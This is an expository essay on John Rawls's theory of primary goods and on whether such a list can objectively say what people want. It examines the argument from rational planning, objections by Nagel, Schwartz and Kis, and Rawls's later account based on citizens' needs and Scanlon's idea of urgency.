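# Primary goods, and whether a shared list can say objectively what people want

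## What primary goods are, and what it would mean for a list of them to be objective

Primary goods are what John Rawls, an American political philosopher, thought any rational person wants, whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, positions of authority, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) used the list to compare how well placed people are, in order to judge whether their society is just. Other philosophers and economists have since proposed rival lists, and they disagree about what any such list can show. A list might describe what people happen to want, what they need, or what would do them good, and each of these requires different evidence.

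### Why a society needs a list

Citizens of a free country disagree about how to live. One person builds a life around prayer, another around a family business, another around climbing mountains. Rawls calls a person's view of what makes their own life worth living a "conception of the good". In "Social Unity and Primary Goods", in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he assumes that many of these conceptions conflict, that they cannot be compared on a common scale, and that fully rational people hold them, so more thinking will not end the disagreement.

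The society still has to identify who is worse off. Tax law, schools and the rules for filling public offices favour some people over others, and nobody can judge whether the worse off are treated fairly without knowing who they are. Judging that one person is better or worse off than another is called an interpersonal comparison. Utilitarians, who judge institutions by the satisfaction they produce, have tended to see the difficulty as one of knowledge. Satisfaction is inside people's heads, so the theorist needs a good enough indicator of it. Rawls thinks the main difficulty is moral and practical. He argues that even if satisfaction could be measured perfectly, the comparisons would have to reflect values that it makes sense to pursue, and citizens who disagree about how to live have no agreed way to rate one another's success.

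Rawls compares only the means people have, not how well their lives go. People with very different final aims need roughly the same means to pursue them, and he holds that this partial similarity is enough for questions of justice.

### The original position and the two principles

Rawls reaches his principles of justice through a thought experiment, the original position. Parties who represent the citizens of a society must agree on principles for its main institutions, choosing from a short list drawn from the history of political philosophy. A "veil of ignorance" keeps each party from knowing the social position, talents and conception of the good of the person it represents. A party that knew its client was rich or Catholic could hold out for principles that favour the rich or Catholics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares the parties to trustees who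 each do the best they can for their own client and take no interest in anyone else's.

Behind the veil, a trustee doesn't know the aims of the person it represents, and some critics concluded that it therefore can't choose rationally. Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, introduces primary goods to solve this problem. The trustee can ask which social conditions and all-purpose means people generally need to pursue their aims, whatever those are, and to develop what Rawls calls the two moral powers. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. A trustee who knows only this can still rank one set of institutions above another.

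Rawls argues that the parties would settle on two principles:

1. Each person has an equal right to a fully adequate scheme of basic liberties, compatible with the same scheme for everyone.
2. Social and economic inequalities must attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

The first principle takes priority over the second, and within the second, fair opportunity takes priority over the benefit of the least advantaged. The list is also needed to identify the least advantaged, whom Rawls defines as the people with the lowest index of primary goods over a complete life. An index is a single score that combines the goods according to their weights.

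### The five headings

The 1982 essay in Sen and Williams groups the goods as follows:

- (a) the basic liberties: freedom of thought and conscience, freedom of association, the liberty and integrity of the person, the freedoms that come with the rule of law, and the political liberties;
- (b) freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities;
- (c) the powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility, above all in the main political and economic institutions;
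- (d) income and wealth;
- (e) the social bases of self-respect.

In a society that satisfies both principles, everyone has the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so citizens can differ only in (c), (d) and (e). For much of the essay, Rawls simplifies further and compares people by income and wealth alone.

"Powers" under (c) are the legal and institutional abilities that go with an office, such as a judge's authority to hear a case, not personal influence. Heading (e) covers the features of institutions that normally allow people a lively sense of their own worth, rather than the feeling itself. Rawls was looser about this in *A Theory of Justice*, where he at one point names a sense of one's own worth as the primary good. The later wording suits his purpose better because an outsider can inspect a constitution far more easily than a citizen's self-esteem.

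All five headings list *social* primary goods, which a society's main institutions distribute or define. Rawls also recognises natural primary goods: health and vigour, intelligence and imagination. These too are useful whatever a person's plans, but institutions control them less directly, though they influence who has them. Because the five-part list omits natural goods, a chronically ill person with an average income and full civil rights is, by its measure, no worse off than a healthy neighbour with the same income and rights. Rawls handled this by assuming that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range. In 1982 he conceded that special medical needs may call for a different notion, such as the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities, which are people's real opportunities to do or be something.

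### Why the list is not a theory of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than just useful for getting something else. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted accounts of well-being into three kinds, and this division is now standard.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out a familiar objection based on an imagined machine that would give someone a lifetime of delightful but false experiences. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want to write a novel, for example, and not just feel as though they had.

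Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or what they would want if informed. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but causes an intense craving for it every morning, which a free and unlimited supply always satisfies. If well-being were the sum of satisfied desires, getting someone addicted would benefit them. Parfit thinks a desire theorist does better to count only "global" preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this version getting them addicted would not benefit them.

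Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's sample list includes knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. He counts deception, betrayal and the loss of liberty or dignity among the bad things. Critics find such lists elitist.

Rawls's list serves a different purpose from those in this last family, though it resembles them. Parfit's items are candidates for what makes a life good, whereas Rawls's are means and background conditions. Rawls says that a person's share of them does not measure psychological well-being, success in reaching one's aims, or the merit of those aims. Two people might have equal incomes, for example, but one is content with milk, bread and beans while the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The second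 is worse off by any measure of satisfaction, but the two are equal by Rawls's measure. He defends this result on the grounds that citizens can adjust their tastes to what they can expect to have, and that it would be unfair to give the frugal less to spare others the consequences of their tastes.

In 1971, Rawls drew on his view of what is good for a person, roughly the satisfaction of rational desire, to explain why people want the goods on the list. But someone can use the list without accepting that view. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist could both accept liberty and income as the public basis for comparing citizens while disagreeing about why those goods matter. Some goods may also belong on both a list of primary goods and an objective list of what is good for people. Liberty is a means to most aims, and Parfit's sample objective list includes its loss as something bad in itself.

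### Four things a shared list might assert

Someone who says that a list holds for everybody may mean any of the following.

1. Nearly everyone wants these things. This is a generalisation about human psychology. Surveys and observed choices bear on it directly, and a few exceptions do it no harm.
2. Anyone would want them if rational. Here a survey counts for less, because a respondent who doesn't want the good may simply be reasoning badly. The damaging counterexample is a coherent plan of life that the good would not help, or would hinder.
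3. Anyone needs them. A need is always a need *for* something, such as staying alive or taking part in society as an equal. The evidence is what happens to people who go without, and the person making the claim also has to defend the purpose.
4. They are good for anyone. Nobody can assess this without saying whether "good" means good as a means or good in itself, and the second reading requires a theory of well-being.

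What a person wants can differ from what is good for them. Parfit's addict wants the drug every morning but is no better off for getting it. Conversely, Sen and Williams point out in their introduction that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. Freedom could still be valuable to that person, but a survey of desires would not show this.

In 1971 Rawls relied on the second claim, but he later moved to a version of the third, on which primary goods are what people need as free and equal citizens. He never based the list on the first. In his 1982 essay, he says that we can't settle what counts as a primary good by looking at the final ends people share and asking which means serve them. There may be few such ends, he adds, and those few may not be useful for a theory of justice.

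### Three senses of "objective"

In one sense, a comparison is objective if anyone can check it. Rawls often has this sense in mind. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Primary goods, social*, quote his aim of comparing people by "objective features of citizens' social circumstances open to view". Anyone can investigate whether the law protects freedom of conscience, and whether officials enforce that law, without asking how contented the citizens feel. The answers may be hard to establish, but everyone has access to the same evidence.

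"Objective" can also mean agreed by all. In *A Theory of Justice* Rawls looks for grounds of comparison that people "can recognize and agree to", and for a common measure that reasonable persons can accept. The words "can" and "reasonable" matter because one dissenter would disprove actual unanimity, whereas the possible agreement of reasonable people depends on who counts as reasonable. Agreeing on a measure is also different from checking the facts, since two people may accept the same figures for land ownership and still dispute whether land should count in deciding who is worse off.

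In the most demanding sense, a claim about what is good for people is objective if it is true whatever anyone's attitude. An objective-list theorist who says that knowledge is good for people normally means that it is good even for someone who has no interest in it, and perhaps that it would be good even if nobody thought so. The second is a separate and much stronger claim. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, used a less demanding definition, on which a standard for comparing people is subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of those affected, and objective otherwise. A list of needs that a parliament passed yesterday could be objective in this sense, although it exists only because the members voted for it.

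Rawls's position is closer to Scanlon's than to the objective-list theorist's. He wrote in 1982 that citizens' needs are "objective in a way that desires are not", meaning that a person who claims to need something can be wrong. But he also says that needs are relative to a conception of persons and their role, so what someone needs depends partly on the society's idea of a citizen and is not settled by the person's own attitude. He is reluctant to call the use of primary goods a convention, yet he likens the index to what Scanlon called "a construct put together for the purposes of moral argument".

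### Income as a test case

Income falls under heading (d), and it is a social good because property law, taxation and the labour market shape who gets it. It is a poor candidate for a constituent of well-being. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as its example of something valuable only as a means, and income does not appear on Parfit's sample list. A hedonist would value a schoolteacher's salary of 40,000 dollars a year for the pleasure it buys. A desire theorist would have to add that the same salary could make life go worse for a friar who has vowed to own nothing, because one of his strongest desires about his life is to have no salary.

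The friar is one exception among millions, so he does not refute the claim that nearly everyone wants income. He is a more serious problem for the claim about rationality. Rawls foresaw that once the veil lifts, some people may turn out, for religious or other reasons, not to want more primary goods. He replies that it is still reasonable for the parties to assume that their clients want more, since nobody has to accept a larger share. This is a sensible defence of an assumption made under ignorance, but it does not show that the friar, who knows his own aims, would want income if he reasoned better.

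The friar does need food and shelter, and somebody's income pays for them. But needs like these are limited, so they support a guaranteed minimum more readily than the assumption that more income always leaves a person better placed. It seems safe to say only that income is useful to most people, to a degree that varies with their health, their surroundings and what they are trying to do.

Income is most clearly objective in the sense that it can be publicly checked, which is a large part of its appeal. Rawls admits that measures of income and wealth are hard to devise, but once a society has one, the relative standing of its citizens is "in principle a publicly decidable matter". Agreement is harder to get, because the teacher and the friar can read the same tax records and disagree about which of them is worse off. The teacher's income is higher however either of them feels about money,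 but it does not follow that the teacher leads the better life. Rawls would use his list to make a different judgement, that the teacher is better placed *for purposes of justice*, by a standard that both could accept as citizens although only one of them cares about money. Whether the friar has good reason to accept that standard depends on which of the four claims is used to justify the list.

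## The argument from rational planning

Anyone who claims that all rational people would want the primary goods has to explain what it means to be rational about one's own life. Rawls does this mainly in §15, §25 and chapter VII of *A Theory of Justice*.

1. A person's good is the satisfaction of their rational desires.
2. A desire is rational if it has a place in the plan of life that is rational for that person.
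3. Almost any rational plan goes better with more liberty, opportunity, income and wealth, and with self-respect.
4. People who do not know their own plans can therefore still prefer more of these things to less.

Steps 1 and 2 are definitions, which Rawls works out at length. Step 3 is a claim about the world, and he says much less to defend it. Most of the critics attack step 3 or the inference from it to step 4.

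### What makes a plan rational

Rawls starts his definition of "good" with ordinary objects. A good watch has the properties that it is rational to want in a watch, given what watches are for. Whether it is a good watch for a particular person depends on her circumstances and aims, so a diver and a surgeon may sensibly choose different ones. The definition is morally neutral, so a good assassin is one with the skills that conspirators have reason to want. To judge whether a person's aims are themselves rational, Rawls turns to her plan of life.

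For Rawls, a plan of life is a loose hierarchy of aims, fairly definite about the near future and vague about old age, which a person fills in as she learns more. It must satisfy certain principles of rational choice. Several plans will usually do so, and the rational one is the plan she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. Rawls adapts this idea from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and calls it "deliberative rationality". Because the choice is hypothetical, people can be wrong about their own good, and a lucky few may live well without ever planning.

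Rawls illustrates the principles of choice with a holiday. The principle of effective means is that a traveller should achieve a given aim with as few resources as possible. The principle of inclusiveness is that she should choose Paris over Rome if she can do everything in Paris that she wanted to do in Rome, and something else besides. The principle of greater likelihood is that she should choose Paris if the two cities offer much the same things but some of them are more likely to succeed in Paris.

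Rawls says that over a whole life, the principles of effective means and inclusiveness together favour having greater means and developing wider interests, other things equal. This is the closest he comes to deriving a preference for more over less. But inclusiveness is harder to defend for a life than for a holiday. The traveller already has her wishes, but someone choosing a career is partly choosing which wishes to have, and might say that he loses nothing by never acquiring a taste for opera.

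Rawls gives two answers. One is that happiness depends partly on the proportion of one's aims that one achieves, and adding an achievable aim tends to raise that proportion. Someone who achieves eight aims out of ten, then adds another and achieves it, goes from 80 per cent to about 82. Rawls notes that there is no such gain for a person whose existing aims are all safely provided for.

Rawls's other answer is the Aristotelian Principle, his psychological generalisation that people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more the more complex those abilities are. Someone who can play both chess and checkers, for example, will generally prefer chess. Rawls thinks that everyday life and the behaviour of children support the principle, but he allows for exceptions. He imagines a man who is clever enough to earn his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only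 pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls would first suspect a neurosis. But if the man really enjoyed nothing else and could not change, Rawls accepts that counting grass would be good for him.

Rawls can't say, as an objective-list theorist could, that the grass-counter is missing out on friendship or knowledge, because on Rawls's account the man's good depends on the plan that is rational for him. Rawls points out that his definition of a person's good would hold even if the Aristotelian Principle were false. The list of primary goods is less secure, because he derives it from that definition and general facts about human beings, including the Aristotelian Principle. The grass-counter needs access to lawns, free afternoons and enough in fees to live on, but it is unclear what he would do with twice the income.

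### From plans to the list

Rawls says that a plan which made no allowance for primary goods could not succeed. But he declines to argue this for each good on the list, "since their claims seem evident enough". He cannot fill the gap by saying that a just society would give people these goods, because he derives the principles of justice partly from the list, so the argument would be circular. He has to rely on what he calls the "thin theory" of the good, which uses only the idea of rational planning and general facts about people.

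Rawls's thin theory of the good contains the materials for a better argument than the one he gives. Under its principle of postponement, someone who may later want any of several things, but doesn't yet know which, should keep them all possible. Legal freedom and money are good ways of doing that. A student who can't tell whether she will want to be a nurse or a carpenter has reason to want both trades open to her and some savings for the training. This argument for preferring flexible means is weaker for people whose aims are already fixed.

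Rawls calls self-respect perhaps the most important primary good, although it is not a flexible means of this kind. He takes it to consist of a person's conviction that her plan is worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry it out. Without the conviction she can't take pleasure in what she is doing, and without the confidence she gives up. Money and liberty are of little use to her if she thinks nothing she could do with them is worth the trouble. Every plan therefore depends on self-respect, and Rawls concludes that the parties would avoid "at almost any cost" the social conditions that undermine it.

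He also says that people tend to have self-respect when their activities stretch their abilities and when others whom they esteem appreciate what they do. This doesn't require great talent. Belonging to one group whose members value one another's efforts is normally enough. A village choir can support self-respect as well as a national opera company can, because what matters is how well the activity suits the people in it.

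In §25 Rawls has the parties in the original position accept the thin theory, so they assume that they normally prefer more primary goods to less. He compares them to players who want as many points as possible and don't care how many the others score.

### A monk under a vow of poverty

Suppose that a party's client turns out to be a monk in an enclosed order who has vowed to own nothing, like the friar whose case raised a difficulty about income. He strongly wants some of the goods on the list, including freedom of conscience and association, because a state that banned monasteries would destroy his plan. He needs self-respect as much as anyone, and his community supplies it. His attitude to opportunity is more complicated, because he was glad that the monastery was open to him but entered it to give up other careers. He wants no personal income.

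Nothing in Rawls's tests makes this plan irrational. The monk does not break the principle of effective means, since poverty is part of his aim, not an ineffective means to some other aim. The principle of inclusiveness applies only if another plan would achieve all of his aims and more, and no plan that includes property can achieve his aim of owning nothing. The point about proportions doesn't apply to him either if his few aims are all provided for. He might fail the test of deliberative rationality if he had taken his vows in ignorance, but there is no reason to assume that every monk did.

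Rawls's reply that nobody has to accept a larger share works as a rule for acting in ignorance because securing too much for a client is a less serious mistake than securing too little. A client who turns out to be a monk can turn down a large share, but one who turns out to want a family of six is stuck with a small one. Rawls also judges a society mainly from the positions in which people start, and leaves aside most of those they enter voluntarily, so a man who could have been a lawyer presumably doesn't join the least advantaged by taking vows.

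The reply covers only what the monk can refuse, such as a salary. He can't refuse the effects of other people's salaries. Rising incomes may bring a motorway and a shopping centre to the edge of the monastery's land, or young men with more money may lose interest in becoming novices, and his own poverty does not protect him from either. The parties are choosing institutions for a whole society, and the monk may have views about that society as well as about his own share of its goods.

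### The charge of individualism

Some early critics thought the problem extended far beyond rare cases like monks, because the list suits people who pursue private aims with private means. Rawls replied to one of them, Michael Teitelman, in *Theory of Justice: Reply to Lyons and Teitelman* (1972). Adina Schwartz made the charge more concrete in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). According to Adrian Piper's summary in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Schwartz argued that parties who prefer more primary goods will help to bring about a society based on a preference for more wealth. Someone who then discovered that she was a socialist would find that society unacceptable. Being able to refuse a larger share would not help her, because she objects to how everyone lives.

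Thomas Nagel objected in the same year that primary goods do not serve all conceptions of the good equally, because they favour aims that individuals can pursue separately over aims that depend on relations between people. In Piper's summary, Nagel concluded that the parties may have to commit to arrangements that, once the veil lifts, go against their deepest convictions.

Rawls has a partial answer. The parties take no interest in one another, but he warns against assuming the same of citizens in a just society, who may be as generous or as communal as they like. His principles do not require capitalism either. In the preface to the revised edition, he leaves open whether a society of widely spread private ownership or a liberal form of socialism would realise them better. Schwartz's socialist could therefore have publicly owned factories, but that won't be enough for her if she thinks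 a good society would care less about getting richer.

Piper points out that these critics treat the parties as the same people who will later live in the society and remember what they agreed to. Rawls calls the parties "theoretically defined individuals", and on that reading no socialist will later discover that she agreed to the wrong contract. But the critics' complaint doesn't depend on her having agreed to anything, because the parties can still represent her badly, just as a trustee can serve a client badly without the client being present.

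Nagel's objection points to a gap between steps 3 and 4. Suppose an extra 5,000 dollars a year would help with every plan. A documentary film-maker could buy the camera she needs, while a hill-walker could buy better boots but little else of use. The money is useful to both, but much more useful to the film-maker. A party choosing for the film-maker might therefore prefer a society with higher incomes, while a party choosing for the hill-walker might prefer one with more open countryside.

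Rawls can still compare people's shares, because he compares only their means. But the gap matters for the choice in the original position, because he claims that the parties can choose well without knowing whom they represent.

### Why the contract needs neutral goods

The Hungarian philosopher János Kis turned this difficulty into an argument against the contract itself. In his reconstruction of the parties' reasoning in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2002), they have only their preference for more primary goods to guide them. Acting on that preference is always rational only if nobody can turn out to have a conflicting aim that matters more. If some people do have such aims, a party may be choosing for one of them, and the veil prevents it from knowing whether it is. So although Rawls says that he makes no restrictive assumptions about conceptions of the good, beyond requiring them to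 be rational, he has to assume that primary goods are neutral between those conceptions.

Kis tests the assumption on two kinds of society, both of which protect the basic liberties. In the individualist one, people own things privately, trade with strangers and join or leave associations as they please. In the communalist one, they have overlapping claims to the same resources, owe open-ended help to particular relatives and neighbours, and belong from birth to a group that shapes what they do. Rawls's account bases self-respect on equal rights and freely joined associations, so it favours the individualist society. A communalist thinks self-respect should come from belonging and tradition. Kis sees this as an ethical disagreement about the right grounds for self-respect, so evidence about which society makes people feel more secure would not settle it.

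Kis then considers three ways of defending the list. Allen Buchanan argued in 1975 that rational people know they may be wrong about how to live, so they will want free speech to help them discover their mistakes and wealth to pursue whatever aims they adopt next. This would apply even to the monk, who might later lose his faith. Kis answers that a person can accept that he may be wrong without preparing to change his mind. He gives the example of an ascetic who, because there is so much misery in the world, works very hard and gives away everything beyond bare subsistence. If the ascetic starts saving in case he becomes a hedonist, he is already failing to live by his convictions.

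Kis seems right about the saving, but the ascetic is a weaker counterexample to the list than the monk. The ascetic wants a high income so that he can give more away. Kis also describes a conservative who is a bigger problem for Rawls. He thinks that open debate destroys valuable traditions, so he favours censorship for the public and freedom of thought for a prudent few. He could want a great deal of liberty for himself without wanting everyone to have it.

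In 1989, Will Kymlicka defended the list by arguing that communal ways of life need willing partners. If too few people join, they have freely judged other lives to be better, and the list is not to blame. Kis replies that a communal order can collapse without anyone choosing to end it. In a village where households with a surplus give to those in need, one household might sell part of its surplus in a good year to raise its income, expecting its neighbours to keep helping in bad years. If many others do the same, the gifts will have stopped by the time a bad year comes, and families will have to borrow on the market, even though none of them wanted mutual help to end.

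Kis offers this as a possible mechanism, not a documented case. That is enough for his purpose, because it shows that the spread of markets does not prove that people preferred a market society. It also shows why wanting more for oneself differs from wanting everyone to have more. A household choosing between two incomes for itself, with the rest of the village unchanged, will take the higher one, but the parties have to compare whole villages.

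The remaining defence is to compare, among the people with the lowest incomes in each society, the burden on a communalist in the market society with the burden on an individualist in the communal one. But the size of each burden depends on whose view of self-respect is correct, so comparing them requires an answer to the question that neutral goods were supposed to avoid.

Kis concludes that Rawls faces a dilemma. Behind the veil of ignorance, the parties can't tell whether more primary goods would benefit their clients. Without it, they know who they are and will bargain from unequal positions. It doesn't help to replace the list with a single resource that can become any object a person wants, like the "manna" imagined by the legal theorist Bruce Ackerman. Real people hold particular rights and possessions, and someone would still have to decide which bundles of them are equal. Parties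 who wanted only as much manna as possible would also have no reason to put liberty ahead of wealth.

This is too strong as it stands. Kis works from the 1971 edition, in which Rawls called primary goods "necessary means" whatever a person's ends. In the revised edition, the parties assume only that they *normally* prefer more primary goods. It can be rational to act on a generalisation with exceptions when nothing better is available. For example, someone packing a bag for a stranger, with no idea where the stranger is going, has good reason to include some cash.

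But Rawls cannot easily treat the exceptions as acceptable losses, because he wants the parties to be extremely cautious. In §64 he says that they cannot agree to principles that might lead to self-reproach if the least happy possibilities came about. For the communalist, one such possibility is a prosperous, free society in which nobody owes anything to their neighbours. A party that measures outcomes only in primary goods would count that society as a success, so its caution would not protect the communalist.

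In the preface to the revised edition, dated 1990, Rawls writes that his argument in chapter VII was ambiguous about whether primary goods depend only on human psychology or also on a moral ideal of the person. He decided that they depend on the ideal too, which is why he later appealed to the needs of citizens.

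## The argument from what citizens need

Rawls changed the basis of the list in stages. In February and March 1975 he revised the English text of *A Theory of Justice* for a German translation, and the 1999 edition incorporates those revisions. In its preface, Rawls counts the original account of primary goods among the book's serious weaknesses. He began to change it at §15, but he says these changes fall short of the fuller statement he published in 1982. He altered little after chapter IV, so the revised edition keeps the account of rational plans in chapter VII and contains the old argument alongside parts of the new one.

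Rawls states the argument more fully in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", his essay in Sen and Williams's collection. In a footnote he thanks several people for helping him remove the ambiguity about psychology and the moral ideal, including Michael Teitelman, whom he had answered in print ten years earlier.

On the new account, primary goods are what people need "in their status as free and equal citizens" and as normal, fully cooperating members of society over a complete life. The monk was a problem for the old definition, but the new one does not depend on what he wants. To refute it, a critic would have to show that someone could do everything a citizen does without the good in question.

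### The two powers and the interests attached to them

Rawls starts from the idea of society as cooperation on terms that every participant could reasonably accept. To take part, a person must have the two moral powers. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, explain why Rawls requires both. Without a conception of the good, a person would have no aims to advance by cooperating, and without a sense of justice, they would not recognise that other people's claims count.

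Both powers are fairly ordinary. A shopkeeper who declares her cash sales because she thinks the tax is fair is using the first, and a man who wonders at forty whether he still believes what his church taught him is using the second. Rawls does not give more to people who have more of these powers. An unusually fair-minded citizen may make a better judge, but she has the same standing as everyone else who reaches the minimum.

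Rawls then gives each person a "highest-order" interest in developing and exercising each power. Each person also has a "higher-order" interest, ranked below these, in advancing whatever conception of the good they have at the time. Suppose that a devout woman would find it easier to live her faith if the law punished people for leaving it, because her congregation would stay together. The same law would take away her own freedom to reconsider. On Rawls's ranking, her interest in keeping that freedom comes first, even if she has never doubted her faith.

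This ranking can be read as a psychological claim or as part of an ideal that a society uses when it designs its laws. Rawls writes that the two interests "move" people, which sounds like psychology, but that claim would be false of anyone who cares more about keeping her faith than about being able to question it. He also writes that we "ascribe" needs to citizens because we regard them as free and equal, which suggests that the ranking belongs to an ideal. On that reading, such a person is not a counterexample. The preface supports the second reading, and the rest of the argument makes better sense on it.

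### How the five goods follow

Of the primary goods, the basic liberties are most closely connected to the two powers. Rawls says that people need freedom of thought and conscience to develop and use the capacity to choose and revise a conception of the good, and that they need the basic liberties to develop and use a sense of justice. In the preface he summarises a later version of this argument, built on two "fundamental cases" in which citizens judge whether their society's main institutions are just and work out how to live. The liberties are meant to make both kinds of judgement free, informed and effective. For example, a voter judging whether a new election law is fair has to be able to hear from the people it would keep from voting, and someone who doubts her religion has to be able to read its critics.

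Freedom of movement and choice of occupation let people pursue their aims and act on a decision to change them. A carpenter who decides he would rather be a nurse gains little from the decision if the law requires him to remain a carpenter.

The case for the powers of office is weaker. Rawls says in a single sentence that they give scope to "various self-governing and social capacities of the self". But most people never become judges or ministers, and they are still full citizens. The argument supports opening such positions to everyone, and perhaps having plenty of modest ones, on school boards and in union branches.

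For income and wealth, Rawls says only that they are means with an exchange value, useful for a wide range of ends. This is almost the same as the old argument, and it doesn't rely on the moral powers. It also fits badly with talk of needs. A citizen's need for money is limited, like the friar's need for food and shelter, but the part of Rawls's second principle that deals with income requires a society to make the prospects of the least advantaged as good as possible, with no point at which they have enough.

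Rawls also asks why citizens who are equals and have the same needs shouldn't all get the same share of everything. He answers that the parties in the original position can know that the citizens they represent need primary goods without agreeing to strict equality, because an unequal division may leave the worst-off with more. This answer assumes that more is better, and for income that assumption still depends on money being useful for most life plans.

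Rawls says that citizens normally need the social bases of self-respect to realise their highest-order interests and pursue their aims with confidence. A law that gave members of one ethnic group half a vote each would damage this good even for those who never voted, because it would publicly give them a lower status than other citizens.

The new argument is strongest when it explains how the goods should be ranked. As Kis pointed out, parties who merely wanted as many useful things as possible would have no clear reason to put liberty before wealth. If their interests in the two powers come first, they do have a reason, because the liberties serve those interests more directly than money does. This gives Rawls a basis for defending the priority of liberty, though he says it needs a much longer defence than the essay gives it.

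### What a survey could settle

Because Rawls doesn't derive the list from the ends people share, a survey of those ends can't change it. If a survey of sixty countries found that nearly everybody wants children, and that a spare bedroom is the most useful thing for raising them, spare bedrooms still would not become a primary good. Freedom of conscience would stay on the list even if the same survey found that most people were indifferent to it. Rawls says that knowledge of social life affects the choice of goods only in the light of a conception of the person "given in advance".

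The list still depends partly on evidence. The claim that citizens need something in order to develop a capacity is causal, and Rawls concedes that his derivations presuppose "various general facts about human wants and abilities". He mentions what people require at different stages of life and how they depend on one another. Suppose psychologists found that children who grew up under strict censorship became just as able to question their upbringing as anyone else. That would remove one reason for calling freedom of thought a need, though adults would still need it to act on their questions. So research on how people develop, unlike a survey of what they want, could count against an item on the list.

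Rawls cites no research of this kind. He points to the history of democratic institutions as evidence that a society can secure these goods for everyone. This history reasonably supports the claim that the scheme can work, but it gives weaker support to each of the five derivations, which he says he will assume are "clear enough for our purposes".

Rawls's claim that needs are objective in a way that desires are not depends on tying needs to a role. He compares three ways of deciding what to give someone. We choose a birthday present by what a friend would like. A doctor considers what treatment will restore a patient's health and how urgently it is needed. A teacher deciding how to guide a pupil may consider how hard the pupil has tried. Rawls thinks justice is most like the doctor's case, with the role of citizen replacing that of patient.

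When someone claims to need something in a particular role, other people can check the claim. Nobody is in a position to contradict a man who says he wants a yacht, but if he says he needs one as a citizen, his neighbours can point out that he votes, worships and changes jobs perfectly well without it. A citizen can also have a need that he doesn't feel. Rawls treats the basic liberties as inalienable, so any agreement to give them up is void from the start. A monk may sincerely promise his abbot lifelong obedience, but if he leaves twenty years later, the police may not bring him back.

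### Expensive tastes and responsibility for ends

The economist Kenneth Arrow had objected in a 1973 review that comparing people by income is unfair because their needs and preferences differ. Rawls put aside the differences that come from illness. He defended his position on those that come from taste, using the example of a man who is distraught without expensive wines.

The wine-lover is less satisfied than a frugal neighbour on the same income, but Rawls says the objector must also show that it is unreasonable to hold the wine-lover responsible for his preferences. Rawls thinks that anyone who argues this way treats citizens as "passive carriers of desires", whose cravings simply happen to them. The second moral power includes the ability to revise one's aims, so a theory that credits people with that power can expect them to use it.

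Rawls derives from this what he calls a social division of responsibility. Citizens as a body are responsible for maintaining the basic liberties and fair opportunity, and for giving everyone a fair share of the other goods. Individuals and associations are responsible for fitting their aims to the share they can expect. If a small congregation wants a cathedral, its members can save up for one or make do with a hall. The strength of their desire gives them no claim on other people's taxes. Rawls compares this with religious toleration, under which a majority's horror at a minority's worship, however sincere, carries no weight.

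This reply contains two ideas, and the second is better. The first is Rawls's claim that people with expensive tastes would be asking others to pay for their "lack of foresight or self-discipline". This is a claim about how they acquired those tastes, and it is often false. A woman who learned to like good wine at her parents' table, and whose family then lost its money, was not careless. The division of responsibility needs only the second idea, that she can adjust from now on and that it is fairer to ask this of her than to make her neighbours pay.

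Even that is too strong for some aims. A man who believes that God requires him to make an expensive pilgrimage can't decide to believe that a cheaper one would be enough. Rawls would give him nothing extra, but Rawls couldn't defend this by saying that the man should have managed his preferences better. He would have to say that it is unfair to make citizens who don't share the belief pay for the pilgrimage through their taxes. That argument would hold even if nobody could change their aims.

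The arrangement also depends on the share being fair. It would be harsh to tell a tenant farmer whose landlord takes most of the crop that he ought to want less. Rawls is describing a society that already satisfies his principles. In any other society, people who have lowered their hopes to fit their income may simply have got used to injustice.

### Scanlon on urgency

In another footnote Rawls says that he had revised an earlier sketch of these assumptions and believes the new version agrees with "Preference and Urgency". Scanlon begins that article by noting that moral arguments repeatedly need a standard for comparing what different people gain and give up. Principles of distributive justice need one for judging whether shares are equal, and defences of rights need one too.

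Scanlon concludes that we seem to judge the urgency of people's claims by objective standards, which don't rest solely on the preferences of the people affected. Suppose an amateur astronomer would rather have a telescope than a working boiler, while her neighbour just wants his boiler mended. If urgency depended on strength of preference, her claim to help with the telescope could be at least as urgent as his claim to help with the heating, which hardly anyone believes. Scanlon adds that the reasons for using objective standards look inconclusive and may be circular.

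Someone may say that heating is more urgent than astronomy because people are entitled to a warm house. Her reasoning is circular if she then says that they are entitled to it because warmth is more urgent.

Scanlon distinguishes two ways of understanding an objective standard. On the naturalist interpretation, some interests really are more important than others, and a ranking of urgency is correct if it matches that order of importance. On the conventionalist interpretation, people construct the ranking for use in moral argument, and the ranking's merit is that it is "the best available standard of justification that is mutually acceptable" to people whose preferences diverge.

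Rawls sides with the conventionalist, though he is reluctant to speak of a convention. He says his view isn't naturalistic, because the goods depend on a conception of the person. A naturalist would tell the astronomer that she is mistaken about the importance of warmth, whereas a conventionalist can let her go on thinking that nothing matters more than the stars, and ask her to suggest a standard that she and her neighbour could both accept. If she found a better standard, it would have to replace the old one.

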